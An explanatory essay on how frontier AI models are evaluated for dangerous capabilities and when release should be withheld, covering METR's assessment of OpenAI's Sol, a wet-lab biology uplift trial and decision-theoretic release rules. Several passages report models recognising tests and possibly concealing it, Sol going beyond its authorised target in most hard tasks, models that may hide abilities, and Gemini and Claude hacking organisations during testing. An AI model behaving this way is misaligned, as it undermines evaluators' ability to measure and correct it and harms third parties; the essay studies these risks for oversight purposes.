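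METR still concluded that Sol did not reach the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework and would not make fully automated AI research possible. It based this judgement on Sol's scores on other benchmarks, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. These led it to believe that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. The conclusion follows if the best existing models were well below Critical.

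This conclusion is more secure than any of the three estimates because the model was far below the threshold. OpenAI had not even placed Sol at High for AI self-improvement. But the developer supplied the benchmark scores, and a long-term trend is poor evidence against a sudden jump, which evaluators most need to catch before a release. If METR had thought the model was just below the threshold, the same evidence would not have been enough.

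### Models that recognise a test

METR also observed that Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in normal use, or deliberately perform worse than it can. Either would make a test for dangerous capabilities or behaviour understate the danger. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed this kind of awareness about 13 percent of the time in an automated test in 2025, according to G4Media's *„Cred că mă testați”*, a Romanian report of a Guardian story.

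Counting how often a model mentions being tested does not reliably show how often it recognises a test. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, found that Sol mentioned being tested far less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Sol may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have recognised them without saying so. OpenAI acknowledged the second possibility in its report on the model.

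METR reasoned similarly about Sol's misbehaviour. It was reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported fairly obvious faults, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse ones. If later models showed far fewer faults, METR could become more concerned, because the models might have learned to evade detection. In September, OpenAI reported results from a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. Sol, without the safeguards used in its public service, did so 48 percent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Better training may explain the improvement, but on METR's reasoning the score can't rule out better concealment. METR thinks that checking for concealment requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which traditional pre-release testing does not provide.

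### What outside evaluators get to see

METR usually needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model's time horizon, and it sometimes skips models because it lacks the capacity. According to the trial's co-author, companies typically have only days or a few weeks between the end of training and the planned release. Hurried evaluators have less time for elicitation, which biases their results toward underestimating the model's capabilities.

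For the Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, a "railfree" version, and the model's raw reasoning. It also answered a questionnaire about the model's risks. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published. METR says their review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. If a developer used such a right to suppress unfavorable findings, the published evidence would make its models look safer than the evaluators had found them.

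Some evaluators have since gained better access. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (Reuters, October 2026) reported that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers carry out narrower investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's August risk report, is in that tier.

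### A trial overtaken by newer models

A trial with human participants can measure what people achieve with a model's help, which no written test can do. The largest in biology is a wet-lab trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and followed them for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use only the internet. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and two foundations funded the trial, and staff from several AI companies, including Anthropic, helped design and run it.

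The main outcome was completing all the core tasks in a laboratory workflow. Four people with access to models did so (5.2 percent), compared with five people without access (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with access to models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

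The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, notes that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. Detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent with 80 percent power would take about 250 people in each group, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions.

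Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all the tasks in an unplanned analysis, and estimated that access to models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with access to models also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 models on beginners, but not against a moderate one.

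A larger trial would narrow these intervals but leave other questions open. Four new frontier models came out while this one was under way, and the results appeared in February 2026, about six months after the last session. Anthropic cites this delay as a main reason the evidence remains ambiguous. If models keep improving, a trial of old models will underestimate the effect of new ones. Participants may also have used the models poorly, since 40 percent of those with access never uploaded an image, and the result would then underestimate the effect for skilled users. On the other hand, participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so their task was easier than it would be in reality. The trial did not examine how much models help experts.

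Computer-based tests of the same kind of help have produced different results. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that beginners with models outperformed beginners with only the internet, and even outperformed experts. Both studies can be right, because a person may get correct answers from a model without being able to put them into practice. It is also unclear how much help would cross a threshold. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on what counts as meaningful help for a beginner, and Anthropic's threshold, "significantly help", gives no number.

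### When several weak sources are enough

The trial's co-author advises policymakers to consider "the whole portfolio of evidence" instead of relying on one study. Several weak tests can together provide strong evidence. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and three tests each miss a dangerous model 40 percent of the time but never flag a safe one. If their errors are independent, all three would miss a dangerous model only 6.4 percent of the time. Three null results would then lower the probability that the model is dangerous to 0.7 percent.

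The benefit is much smaller if the tests can fail for the same reason. Suppose there is also a 20 percent chance of a shared flaw that would make every test miss a dangerous model, such as poor elicitation or a model that hides its abilities. Three null results then lower the probability that the model is dangerous only to 2.7 percent, and no number of further tests with the same flaw could bring it below 2.2 percent. Combining different kinds of evidence is therefore better. A laboratory trial and a written test have few sources of error in common, whereas two benchmarks run with the same software may share most of theirs. The question is also close to settled if a test that tends to overestimate a capability and one that tends to underestimate it both put a model on the same side of a threshold.

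Combining evidence also works better when the model is far from the threshold, as METR judged Sol to be. METR estimated the speed-up at Anthropic at a factor of about 1.9, based on 11 weeks its staff spent inside the company between August and October 2026. They had internal test scores, data on how Anthropic trains its models, and interviews with the people building them. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and that METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI.

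That range includes the doubling that Anthropic set as its threshold. In August, Anthropic had said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read METR's report and Anthropic's policy and thought the models already had. METR had much more evidence here than it had for Sol, but the answer was less clear because the estimate was so close to the threshold.

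People outside METR and Anthropic can't easily resolve the disagreement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most convincing. In its summary (translated into German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*), METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it, and METR wrote that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

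## How the cost of a missed danger compares with the cost of a false alarm

Whether to hold a model back depends on how likely it is to be dangerous and on how much harm would come from releasing a dangerous model or holding back a safe one. A 2 percent chance of a pandemic is a good reason to hold a model back, but a 2 percent chance of a few defaced websites is a poor one. METR and Anthropic could therefore agree on how likely a model is to be dangerous and still disagree about what to do with it.

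### The decision rule

Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, D the cost of releasing a dangerous model, and d the cost of withholding a safe one. Assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Releasing the model then has an expected cost of p × D, and withholding it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × d. Release is cheaper when the first is smaller than the second, which rearranges to:

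p < d / (D + d)

A developer who considers a missed danger 100 times as bad as a false alarm should withhold a model if the probability that it is dangerous exceeds 1/101, or about 1 percent. This limit depends only on how bad the two errors are relative to each other. The developer should therefore withhold a model that is 98 percent likely to be safe, because its 2 percent chance of being dangerous is above the limit.

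Kaur states the same rule in terms of odds and uses it to calculate how much testing a developer needs. If a missed danger is 100 times as bad as a delay and the odds of danger are even before the test, a null result must lower those odds by a factor of 100. If a harm rate of 1 percent counts as dangerous and 0.5 percent is acceptable, the developer then needs 915 prompts without a harmful answer. If both rates are one-tenth as high, it needs 9,204, and if they are one-hundredth as high, 92,097.

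Developers usually have a third option, which is to release the model with safeguards. Suppose the safeguards cost 1, mostly because the model refuses some legitimate requests, and prevent 90 percent of the harm. The expected cost is then 1 + 0.1 × p × 1,000.

| Probability that the model is dangerous | Plain release | Release with safeguards | Halt | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5 | 1.05 | 10 | Plain release |
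| 2.2% | 22 | 3.2 | 9.8 | Safeguards |
| 20% | 200 | 21 | 8 | Halt |

Plain release has the lowest expected loss when the probability that the model is dangerous is below about 0.11 percent. Release with safeguards has the lowest from there to about 8.2 percent, and a halt has the lowest above that. The middle row uses the 2.2 percent chance of danger that remained in the earlier example after a null result from a test that catches 80 percent of dangerous models. If plain release and a halt were the only options, the developer would have to withhold this model. Releasing it with safeguards has about a third of the expected loss of halting. To justify plain release, the test would have to catch about 99 percent of dangerous models.

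These limits depend heavily on the assumptions. If safeguards cost s and let through a share r of the harm, release without safeguards has the lowest expected cost up to p = s / ((1 − r) × D), and release with safeguards has the lowest from there to p = (d − s) / (r × D + d).

| Assumption changed | Plain release below | Safeguards up to | Cheapest at 2.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11% | 8.2% | Safeguards |
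| Missed danger costs 10,000 | 0.011% | 0.9% | Halt |
| Missed danger costs 100 | 1.1% | 45% | Safeguards |
| False alarm costs 100 | 0.11% | 50% | Safeguards |
| False alarm costs 2 | 0.11% | 1% | Halt |
| Safeguards prevent 50% of harm | 0.2% | 1.8% | Halt |
| Safeguards prevent 99% of harm | 0.1% | 45% | Safeguards |

The cost of a false alarm does not affect the limit for plain release, because the alternative just above that limit is release with safeguards, not a halt. How well the safeguards work mainly affects the upper limit. At a 2.2 percent chance of danger, they must prevent at least 60 percent of the harm to be better than a halt. A developer with an inconclusive capability test may therefore learn more about what to do by testing its safeguards than by testing the model again.

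### What a missed danger costs

The largest part of D is usually the severity of the harm. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimate this severity for cyberattacks by multiplying the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtracting the harm that would have occurred without AI. They start by estimating that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For a model at the level of Claude Mythos Preview, they calculate that keeping the added harm below $1 billion a year would require reducing attackers' effective access to about 1.5 percent of what public access gives them.

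That figure implies roughly $67 billion of added harm a year under public access, and safeguards that prevent 98.5 percent of it. Anterola and colleagues chose many of the inputs themselves and call the percentages illustrative. They took the $1 billion benchmark from Californian law, where it describes a single incident, not a yearly total. The calculation is still useful because it turns the vague question of whether safeguards are good enough into one an auditor could investigate.

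Missing a danger is worse when the result cannot be undone. A company can switch off a model it hosts, which limits the harm once someone notices the problem. It cannot recall published weights, and nobody can recall a pathogen that has begun to spread. The same model can therefore be acceptable as a controlled service but unacceptable as a download.

Customers can weigh a model's risks against its usefulness, but many of the people at risk never agreed to bear that risk, such as the victims of an attack carried out with someone else's model. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several cases from 2026, including Google's report that Gemini had hacked three companies and Anthropic's report that Claude had hacked three organisations. Giving these harms more weight in D is one way to account for the lack of consent. One can also hold that nobody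 may impose more than a certain level of risk on strangers, whatever the benefits, in which case the formula applies only below that limit.

Both of those incidents happened during testing, so a model can do damage while its developer is still finding out what it can do. The assumption that withholding a dangerous model leads to no harm is therefore too optimistic.

A dangerous model may also do a lot of good, so D should be the harm minus that good. Page (1983), in *On the Meaning of the Preponderance Test*, gives the example of a hypothetical anti-nausea drug that may cause birth defects. If it does, 1,000 victims will suffer damage worth $1 million each, or $1 billion in total. The drug also gives 10 million women relief that each values at $30 more than it costs, or $300 million. Banning a harmless drug therefore costs $300 million, and allowing a harmful one costs a net $700 million.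 The formula gives a limit of 30 percent, so a court that puts the probability of harm at 45 percent should rule against the manufacturer, even though the drug is more likely than not to be harmless.

Page distinguishes these social costs from the private costs of a lawsuit, where a wrong verdict costs one side what the other gains. Developers have a similar reason to misjudge the balance, because a company bears most of the lost revenue from a delay but only part of the harm its model does to strangers. If it counts a tenth of D and all of d in the original two-option example, its limit for release rises from 1 percent to 9 percent.

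### What a false alarm costs

Developers are likely to raise false alarms if they treat every passed capability test as proof of danger. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites a passage in which the researcher Luca Righetti points out that passing such a test does not prove that a model is dangerous.

When a company withholds a model, how much users lose depends on the alternatives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If one company holds back a safe model, most users will therefore soon have something similar from another. But the company can also quickly lose its lead. Amodei has said that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos from February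 to June 2026, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports. Given what Mythos could do, this was probably not a false alarm, but Anthropic would have lost just as much of its lead by holding back a safe model.

Investors' reactions are weak evidence of the size of this cost. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on 30 November 2026, the day it announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. But index funds had to buy the stock that day, and the company had already disclosed in its October prospectus a delay of more than a month.

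A halt can also slow safety research, since researchers need access to a model to study it. Developers can avoid much of this delay by restricting what people do with a model instead of withholding it from everyone. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, but exempts work on alignment and security. Outside researchers still depend on the developer for access.

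Another common argument against caution is that a careful developer who stops will be overtaken by a careless one. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two equal competitors racing to deploy artificial general intelligence. A catastrophe would hurt the leader and the follower equally, so the harm appears in both payoffs and cancels out. The point at which they deploy depends on the cost of deploying, the follower's share of the gains and the chance of avoiding catastrophe, but not on how bad the catastrophe would be.

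*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a less pessimistic conclusion. In its model of two rival states, each prefers to pause if it considers losing control of AI bad enough and the other state pauses too. The main difference between the models is whether holding back prevents the disaster. A developer whose rival will release an equally dangerous model next month prevents only a month's harm by waiting, so D is smaller than it looks. If the rival would also wait, D is not reduced. The argument about careless competitors therefore needs evidence about what those competitors would do.

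Repeated false alarms also make people less willing to believe the next warning. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) warns that overly conservative evaluations "risk 'crying wolf'" and burden companies unnecessarily. The Tech Trenches newsletter responded to Anthropic's latest warning with "I have heard this song since 2019." In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win favourable regulation, although Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought the company's leaders were sincere.

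The decision rule can make this problem worse. When a missed danger is worse than a false alarm, the limit for acting tends to be low, so many of the cases just above it are false alarms. Whether false alarms outnumber missed dangers overall also depends on how strong the evidence is in each case. Page imagines 1,000 cases like that of the nausea drug. The court puts the probability of harm at 10 percent in 300 cases, 40 percent in 500 and 80 percent in 200. With a limit of 30 percent, it rules against the manufacturer in the last two groups and expects 340 false positives and 30 false negatives. In the three-option example, about 11 of every 12 models halted just above the 8.2 percent limit would be safe.

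A developer can limit the damage a false alarm does to its credibility by publishing the probability of danger along with its decision. If it says that a model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, nobody can fairly call the warning false when the model turns out to be safe. Observers seldom learn whether a model was dangerous, though. OpenAI stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026 after its researchers raised safety concerns, and the absence of any disaster since then cannot show whether the stop was necessary.

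### Blackstone's ratio

Criminal courts weigh the same two errors but treat the false alarm, convicting an innocent person, as the worse one. In the 1760s the English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/(10 + 1), or about 91 percent. Jellema (2025), in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, traces this calculation to a 1967 article by Kaplan. Benjamin Franklin preferred a ratio of 100 to 1, which gives 99 percent, and Voltaire's ratio of 2 to 1 gives 67 percent.

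For AI models, the judgement would usually be reversed, with a missed danger counted as worse than a false alarm. If it is better to hold back ten safe models than to release one dangerous one, a developer that can only release or withhold a model should withhold any with more than a 9 percent chance of being dangerous. The example with costs of 1,000 and 10 uses Franklin's ratio of 100 to 1 in reverse.

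Kaplan's calculation counts only mistakes and leaves out the good a court does when it convicts a guilty person. Jellema gives one proposal that includes it, scoring a correct acquittal at 0, a correct conviction at 1, a false acquittal at −1 and a false conviction at −10. The threshold then falls to 83 percent, although a false conviction is still ten times as bad as a false acquittal. Other reasonable values for the correct outcomes put it anywhere from 55 to 95 percent. Similarly, people who agree on how much worse a missed AI danger is than a false alarm can still disagree about the limit.

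The ratio of false acquittals to false convictions depends on how many defendants are guilty and how good the evidence is, so a 91 percent threshold for conviction does not by itself produce a ratio of ten to one. *The Elementary Epistemic Arithmetic of Criminal Justice* (2008) therefore proposes comparing an innocent person's risk of false conviction with the risk of becoming a victim of someone wrongly acquitted. This comparison includes the risk to the public, who also bear most of the risk from AI models.

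Jellema mainly discusses preventive sanctions, which some legal systems impose on people whom a court considers likely to commit crimes in future. These sanctions are closer to the AI case than an ordinary trial is, because they too require a decision based on a prediction. Some writers favour a low standard of proof for these sanctions because they consider a missed danger the worse error. But a mistaken sanction can deprive an innocent person of liberty, which delaying a software release doesn't do.

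### Drugs and aircraft

Drug regulators normally limit the chance of approving an ineffective drug to 2.5 percent, regardless of the disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated the limit the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should use to minimise the total harm to patients from approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones. They found that the standard limit was much too strict for pancreatic cancer, where the best limit was between 23.9 and 27.8 percent, and somewhat too lax for prostate cancer, where it was between 1.2 and 1.5 percent.

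Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) explain the difference in an earlier working paper with the same title. They use American data on deaths and disability to score severity from 0 (perfect health) to 1 (death). Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71, prostate cancer 0.05, and the side effects of medical treatment 0.07. Rejecting an effective drug for pancreatic cancer therefore harms each patient about ten times as much as approving a useless one with side effects. For prostate cancer, approving the useless drug is slightly worse. Cirrhosis falls in between, with a best limit of 16.6 percent.

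The same reasoning suggests that developers should accept more risk from a model that meets an urgent need than from one that improves slightly on what people already have. A frontier safety framework with one fixed limit for every model does not account for this difference. However, the comparison with drugs has an important weakness, because a desperate patient's willingness to take a risk does not justify imposing one on others. The patients who might benefit from a drug are mostly the same people who bear its risks, whereas a model used to make a weapon would harm people who gained nothing from it.

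People who want a regulator to approve AI models disagree about whether to imitate the FDA or aviation authorities. Critics of the FDA say it has often kept safe and effective medicines from patients, and they prefer the aviation model because its regulators have a better reputation. Defenders of the FDA comparison reply that aviation regulators face an easier trade-off. Too much caution about aircraft mostly costs money, which airlines can pass on to passengers, so few people complain. The FDA is criticised both for being too slow and for being too lenient. It took longer than Britain to authorise a Covid vaccine, and many experts thought it approved an Alzheimer's drug too readily. Defenders of the comparison think AI regulators should expect both kinds of criticism.

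Whether aviation or FDA drug approval is the better comparison depends on how much harm a delay does. For a model much like others already on the market, a delay does little harm, and aviation is the better comparison. For a model that could speed up the search for a cure, or help defenders fix software flaws before attackers find them, a delay also harms people, as delaying a drug can. The FDA comparison seems better overall because it includes both kinds of case.

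### When the numbers are unknown

The most obvious objection to the rule is that nobody knows p or D even to within a factor of ten. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to support any numerical threshold. A calculation with invented inputs may look more precise than it is.

Page's partial answer to uncertainty about p is to use the average. Suppose a developer thinks p has a 70 percent chance of being 0.1 percent and a 30 percent chance of being 10 percent. The average is about 3.1 percent. In the three-option example, the likelier value would justify plain release, but under the average the developer should add safeguards. Page points out that asking whether p is "more likely than not" below the limit leads to too little caution when the possible harm is large compared with the benefits, because the less likely values can be far above the limit.

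The developer can treat uncertainty about D in the same way. If 100, 1,000 and 10,000 are equally likely, the average is 3,700, and safeguards have the lowest expected loss up to a probability of about 2.4 percent. A model with a 2.2 percent chance of being dangerous would fall just below that limit. The average depends mostly on the highest value, so the developer should put most of its effort into finding out whether that value is realistic.

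Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists cannot report only the evidence and ignore the consequences of error, as some would prefer evaluators to do. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, a problem philosophers call inductive risk. Rudner's examples were the claim that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a poison and the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects, which needs much less evidence. He also wondered how certain the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction.

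Rudner anticipated the reply that scientists could report the probability and let others decide what to do. He answered that stating a probability of 2 percent means accepting the hypothesis that it is 2 percent, which again requires deciding that the evidence is good enough. This answer is not fully convincing, because evaluators can report a range of estimates and the assumptions behind each. But Rudner's argument applies to anyone who announces that a capability is "ruled out". *Inductive Risk* quotes a later version by the philosopher Douglas, in which scientists have a duty to consider the social and ethical consequences of error and set burdens of proof accordingly.

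Anyone who sets a standard of proof therefore implies how bad a missed danger is compared with a false alarm. If a developer must withhold a model unless it is at least 95 percent likely to be safe without safeguards, the rule implies that a missed danger is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. A 75 percent threshold implies that it is only three times as bad. Someone who sets a threshold without estimating these harms still makes this judgement, but makes it harder for others to criticise.

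### Very small chances of very large harms

The rule can give absurd answers when D is enormous. If a missed danger costs 1 billion and a false alarm still costs 10, a developer with only two options may release a model only if the chance of danger is below one in 100 million. If that chance starts at 10 percent, the developer would need a test that misses at most about one in 11 million dangerous models, and no existing evaluation comes close to that. If D is infinite, any chance of danger above zero rules out release.

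Some people will accept this conclusion because extinction would be permanent and would affect everyone. Others reply that withholding a model can also carry a small chance of catastrophe, for instance by letting a reckless developer take the lead or by delaying defences against a pandemic. If that raises d to 10 million, the limit returns to 1 percent. The two risks may still differ in size, but counting remote catastrophes on only one side decides the question in advance.

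A developer can also require a plausible account of how a catastrophe would happen before giving it much weight. This prevents speculation from stopping every release, but it could exclude dangers that nobody has thought of. In practice, developers already accept some chance of disaster. Amodei, quoted by thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero" but can make them very small with the right choices. thezvi objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Anyone who takes Amodei's position should at least say how small the risks must be.

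### Many developers taking small risks

A risk that seems acceptable for one model can become large when many developers accept it. If twelve developers each release four models a year, and each model independently has a 1 percent chance of being dangerous, there is a 38 percent chance that at least one of the 48 models is dangerous.

This does not refute the rule, since 48 releases also bring 48 sets of benefits, but those benefits overlap. If ten similar models are already available, the next one adds little, so withholding it does less harm. In the original example, reducing d from 10 to 1 lowers the limit for release from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. A developer that considers only its own model will tend to overlook this overlap.

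When developers decide separately, it also takes only one overly optimistic developer to release a dangerous model, even if all the others judge correctly. Suppose ten developers have equally dangerous models that none of them should release, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of wrongly judging its own safe enough to release. The chance that at least one of them releases its model is 89 percent.

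Developers acknowledge that the risk is shared. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's description of safety as "a collective action problem" and Google DeepMind's statement that its framework protects society only if other organisations provide similar protection. They propose a common minimum threshold and a shared way to measure it, so that no company gains an advantage by adopting a weaker one. Their lowest cybersecurity threshold would apply once a model can complete a standard simulated attack on a corporate network at all. They argue that this threshold would be justified even if their dollar estimates of the harm were wrong.

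### What waiting can buy

The rule so far is for a developer that has to decide now, but often the developer can wait. It can still release a withheld model later but can never withdraw published weights, which is a reason to wait when it may soon become clearer whether the model is dangerous.

The value of waiting depends on what the developer expects to learn. In the three-option example, safeguards have an expected cost of 3.2 when the chance of danger is 2.2 percent. A perfect test would reduce this to zero, because the developer would halt a dangerous model and release a safe one without safeguards. Waiting for that test is therefore worth at most 3.2. If withholding a safe model for a year costs 10, the developer should wait at most just under four months for the test.

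A realistic test is worth less than a perfect one. If a new test catches 80 percent of the dangerous models that the first one missed, its expected benefit is about 1.8, enough to justify a delay of about two months. If it misses all the models that the first one missed, it has no benefit, however quickly the developer can run it.

Waiting was worthwhile for OpenAI because its further tests of Astra settled the question in three and a half weeks. The laboratory trial with 153 beginners took much longer and left its main question unresolved.

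Some models try to find the best length of delay. In Montazerhodjat and Lo's drug-approval model, every extra trial participant delays an effective drug for all the patients waiting for it. Taking this delay into account, the best trial has 1,027 patients in each group for pancreatic cancer and 2,414 for prostate cancer. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the release of AI models with public weights, subtracts both a yearly cost of delay and the harm that accumulates before release. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) finds that an intermediate delay is best only within a certain range of delay costs. It tests a range of values instead of estimating one, because these costs vary between companies and outsiders cannot observe them directly.

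Waiting for the science of AI risk to mature is unrealistic. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) writes that reaching maturity "could easily take decades" and recommends that companies adopt imperfect risk practices early and keep revising them. He acknowledges that acting too soon could produce badly designed rules that obstruct progress, but warns that acting too slowly could mean tolerating high levels of risk.

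A delay can also be worthwhile without any new information about the model if the developer uses it to improve safeguards. Anthropic intends to use its six-week delay to strengthen security and alignment, and Amodei says the company will extend it if progress is unsatisfactory by January. In the three-option example, if the chance of danger is 2.2 percent, improving safeguards so that they prevent 99 percent of harm instead of 90 percent lowers the expected cost from 3.2 to 1.2. This reduction is slightly larger than the one the new capability test would provide.

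## Whether the developer or the evaluator should bear the burden

In 2023 the AI policy researcher Akash Wasil objected to a common assumption among people who test AI models, that evaluators must find evidence of danger and a model is safe if they find none. Wasil had heard people say that a company should be free to release any model in which ARC Evals, the group that later became METR, could find nothing wrong. Wasil wanted developers to provide evidence that their models are safe, and a government or government-approved body to review it.

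Both rules lead to the same decision when tests clearly show danger or clearly rule it out. When the results are inconclusive, the model goes ahead under the practice Wasil criticised but not under Wasil's rule.

Wasil argued that the developer should bear the burden, as in drug approval, where the company has to do the research. One reason was that losing control of AI would be far worse than getting safe AI some years late. Another was that tests might miss the danger, especially if models hide their abilities or acquire them suddenly. Wasil accepted that progress might be gradual enough for people to notice failures in time, but thought it extremely risky to count on this.

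### Reasons to put the burden on the developer

Developers know more about their models than anyone else, and they know it earlier. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, add that some of this knowledge is tacit, so requiring developers to report it would not give a regulator all of it. They conclude that developers can work out which safety practices are adequate more efficiently than a regulator can specify them.

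The developer can also obtain more evidence. It can postpone a release, pay for a laboratory trial, or train a reference model that has the dangerous ability and check whether the test detects it. Outside evaluators can do little of this without the developer's consent.

Who bears the burden of proof affects how much a developer gains by limiting evaluators' time and access. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. Evaluators would catch 80 percent of dangerous models if they had a month and full access, but only 40 percent if they had a few days. If the evaluators bear the burden, hurrying them triples the chance that a dangerous model gets through, from 20 to 60 percent, and the developer gets to release sooner. If the developer bears the burden, hurrying them weakens its evidence that the model is safe. A null result from the longer test would lower the chance of danger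 to 2.2 percent, but one from the shorter test would lower it only to about 6 percent. A developer that had to get below 3 percent would therefore have a good reason to give the evaluators the month and full access.

Fairness is another argument for placing the burden on the developer. The developer earns the revenue from a release, while many of the people at risk never agreed to the risk. Someone who wants to expose strangers to danger for profit arguably owes them a justification, and the strangers shouldn't have to prove that the danger is real.

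Buhl and colleagues point out that frontier developers are few and well funded, so they can afford to make a case for safety. This may change if frontier models become cheaper to build.

### Is a demand for proof a ban?

Wasil's critics replied that nobody knows what proof of safety would look like for an AI model, so requiring it would amount to banning AI development. One of them said the rule would make sense if some types of model were already known to be safe, because developers could then show that theirs was one of them. Wasil answered that requiring developers to show safety beyond reasonable doubt is quite different from a ban. But Wasil acknowledged that researchers could not yet say concretely what evidence would be enough, and thought developers should err on the side of caution until researchers could.

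This answer concedes a lot, because a standard that nobody can meet effectively bans any model that might be dangerous until someone can meet it. But the objection is to the standard of proof, not to who bears the burden. Developers can show convincingly that a very weak model is harmless, and a regulator could choose a standard that some useful models would meet. The objection is much stronger for models with ambiguous test results, because their developers might be unable to meet even a moderate standard.

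Another worry was that strict rules could keep a responsible developer from building advanced AI first and leave the field to less responsible ones. This problem is serious for a company that accepts the burden voluntarily and less so under a law that applies to every competitor, although the law may not reach developers in other countries.

A different difficulty, raised by a commenter who favoured putting the burden on developers, is that showing a larger model is safe may require building it, which the rule forbids until the developer has shown that it is safe. Developers can partly avoid this circularity by scaling up in small steps. Evidence from one model could justify training a slightly larger one in a secure environment, and tests on the larger model could then justify using it more widely. This works less well if abilities appear suddenly between steps.

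Some supporters thought "burden of evidence" would be a better term, because "proof" suggests certainty. One expected that a developer would in practice report how much effort it had put into red-teaming, in which experts attack a model to find its faults, and say that they had found nothing. Accepting such a report would change the standard as well as the term, because Wasil had objected that finding nothing is not enough.

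### Producing evidence and persuading

The phrase "burden of proof" covers two duties that courts distinguish. The burden of producing evidence is the duty to present enough evidence for the court to consider the question. The party with the burden of persuasion loses if the court is still in doubt at the end. In English criminal law, for example, a defendant who claims self-defence must point to some evidence of it, and the prosecution must then disprove self-defence beyond reasonable doubt.

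The distinction helps with a dispute that began when companies adopted the first frontier safety frameworks. Wasil and others complained that the frameworks let companies keep building larger models until someone showed clear danger, and feared that governments would write the same rule into law. A defender replied that requiring companies to check whether their models are dangerous already puts the burden of proof on them, and that people could then argue about how good the checks were. Anthropic's argument at the time was that tests had placed its model below the next danger level. The defender thought that relying on this argument kept the risk below 1 percent, but that the argument would fail for some later model.

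The defender was right about producing evidence, but the critics correctly noted that being required to look for danger is different from being required to show safety.

| Rule | Who has to produce evidence | What happens if it settles nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators must find danger | Evaluators | The model goes ahead |
| Developer must test for danger | Developer | The model goes ahead |
| Developer must show safety | Developer | The model does not go ahead as planned |

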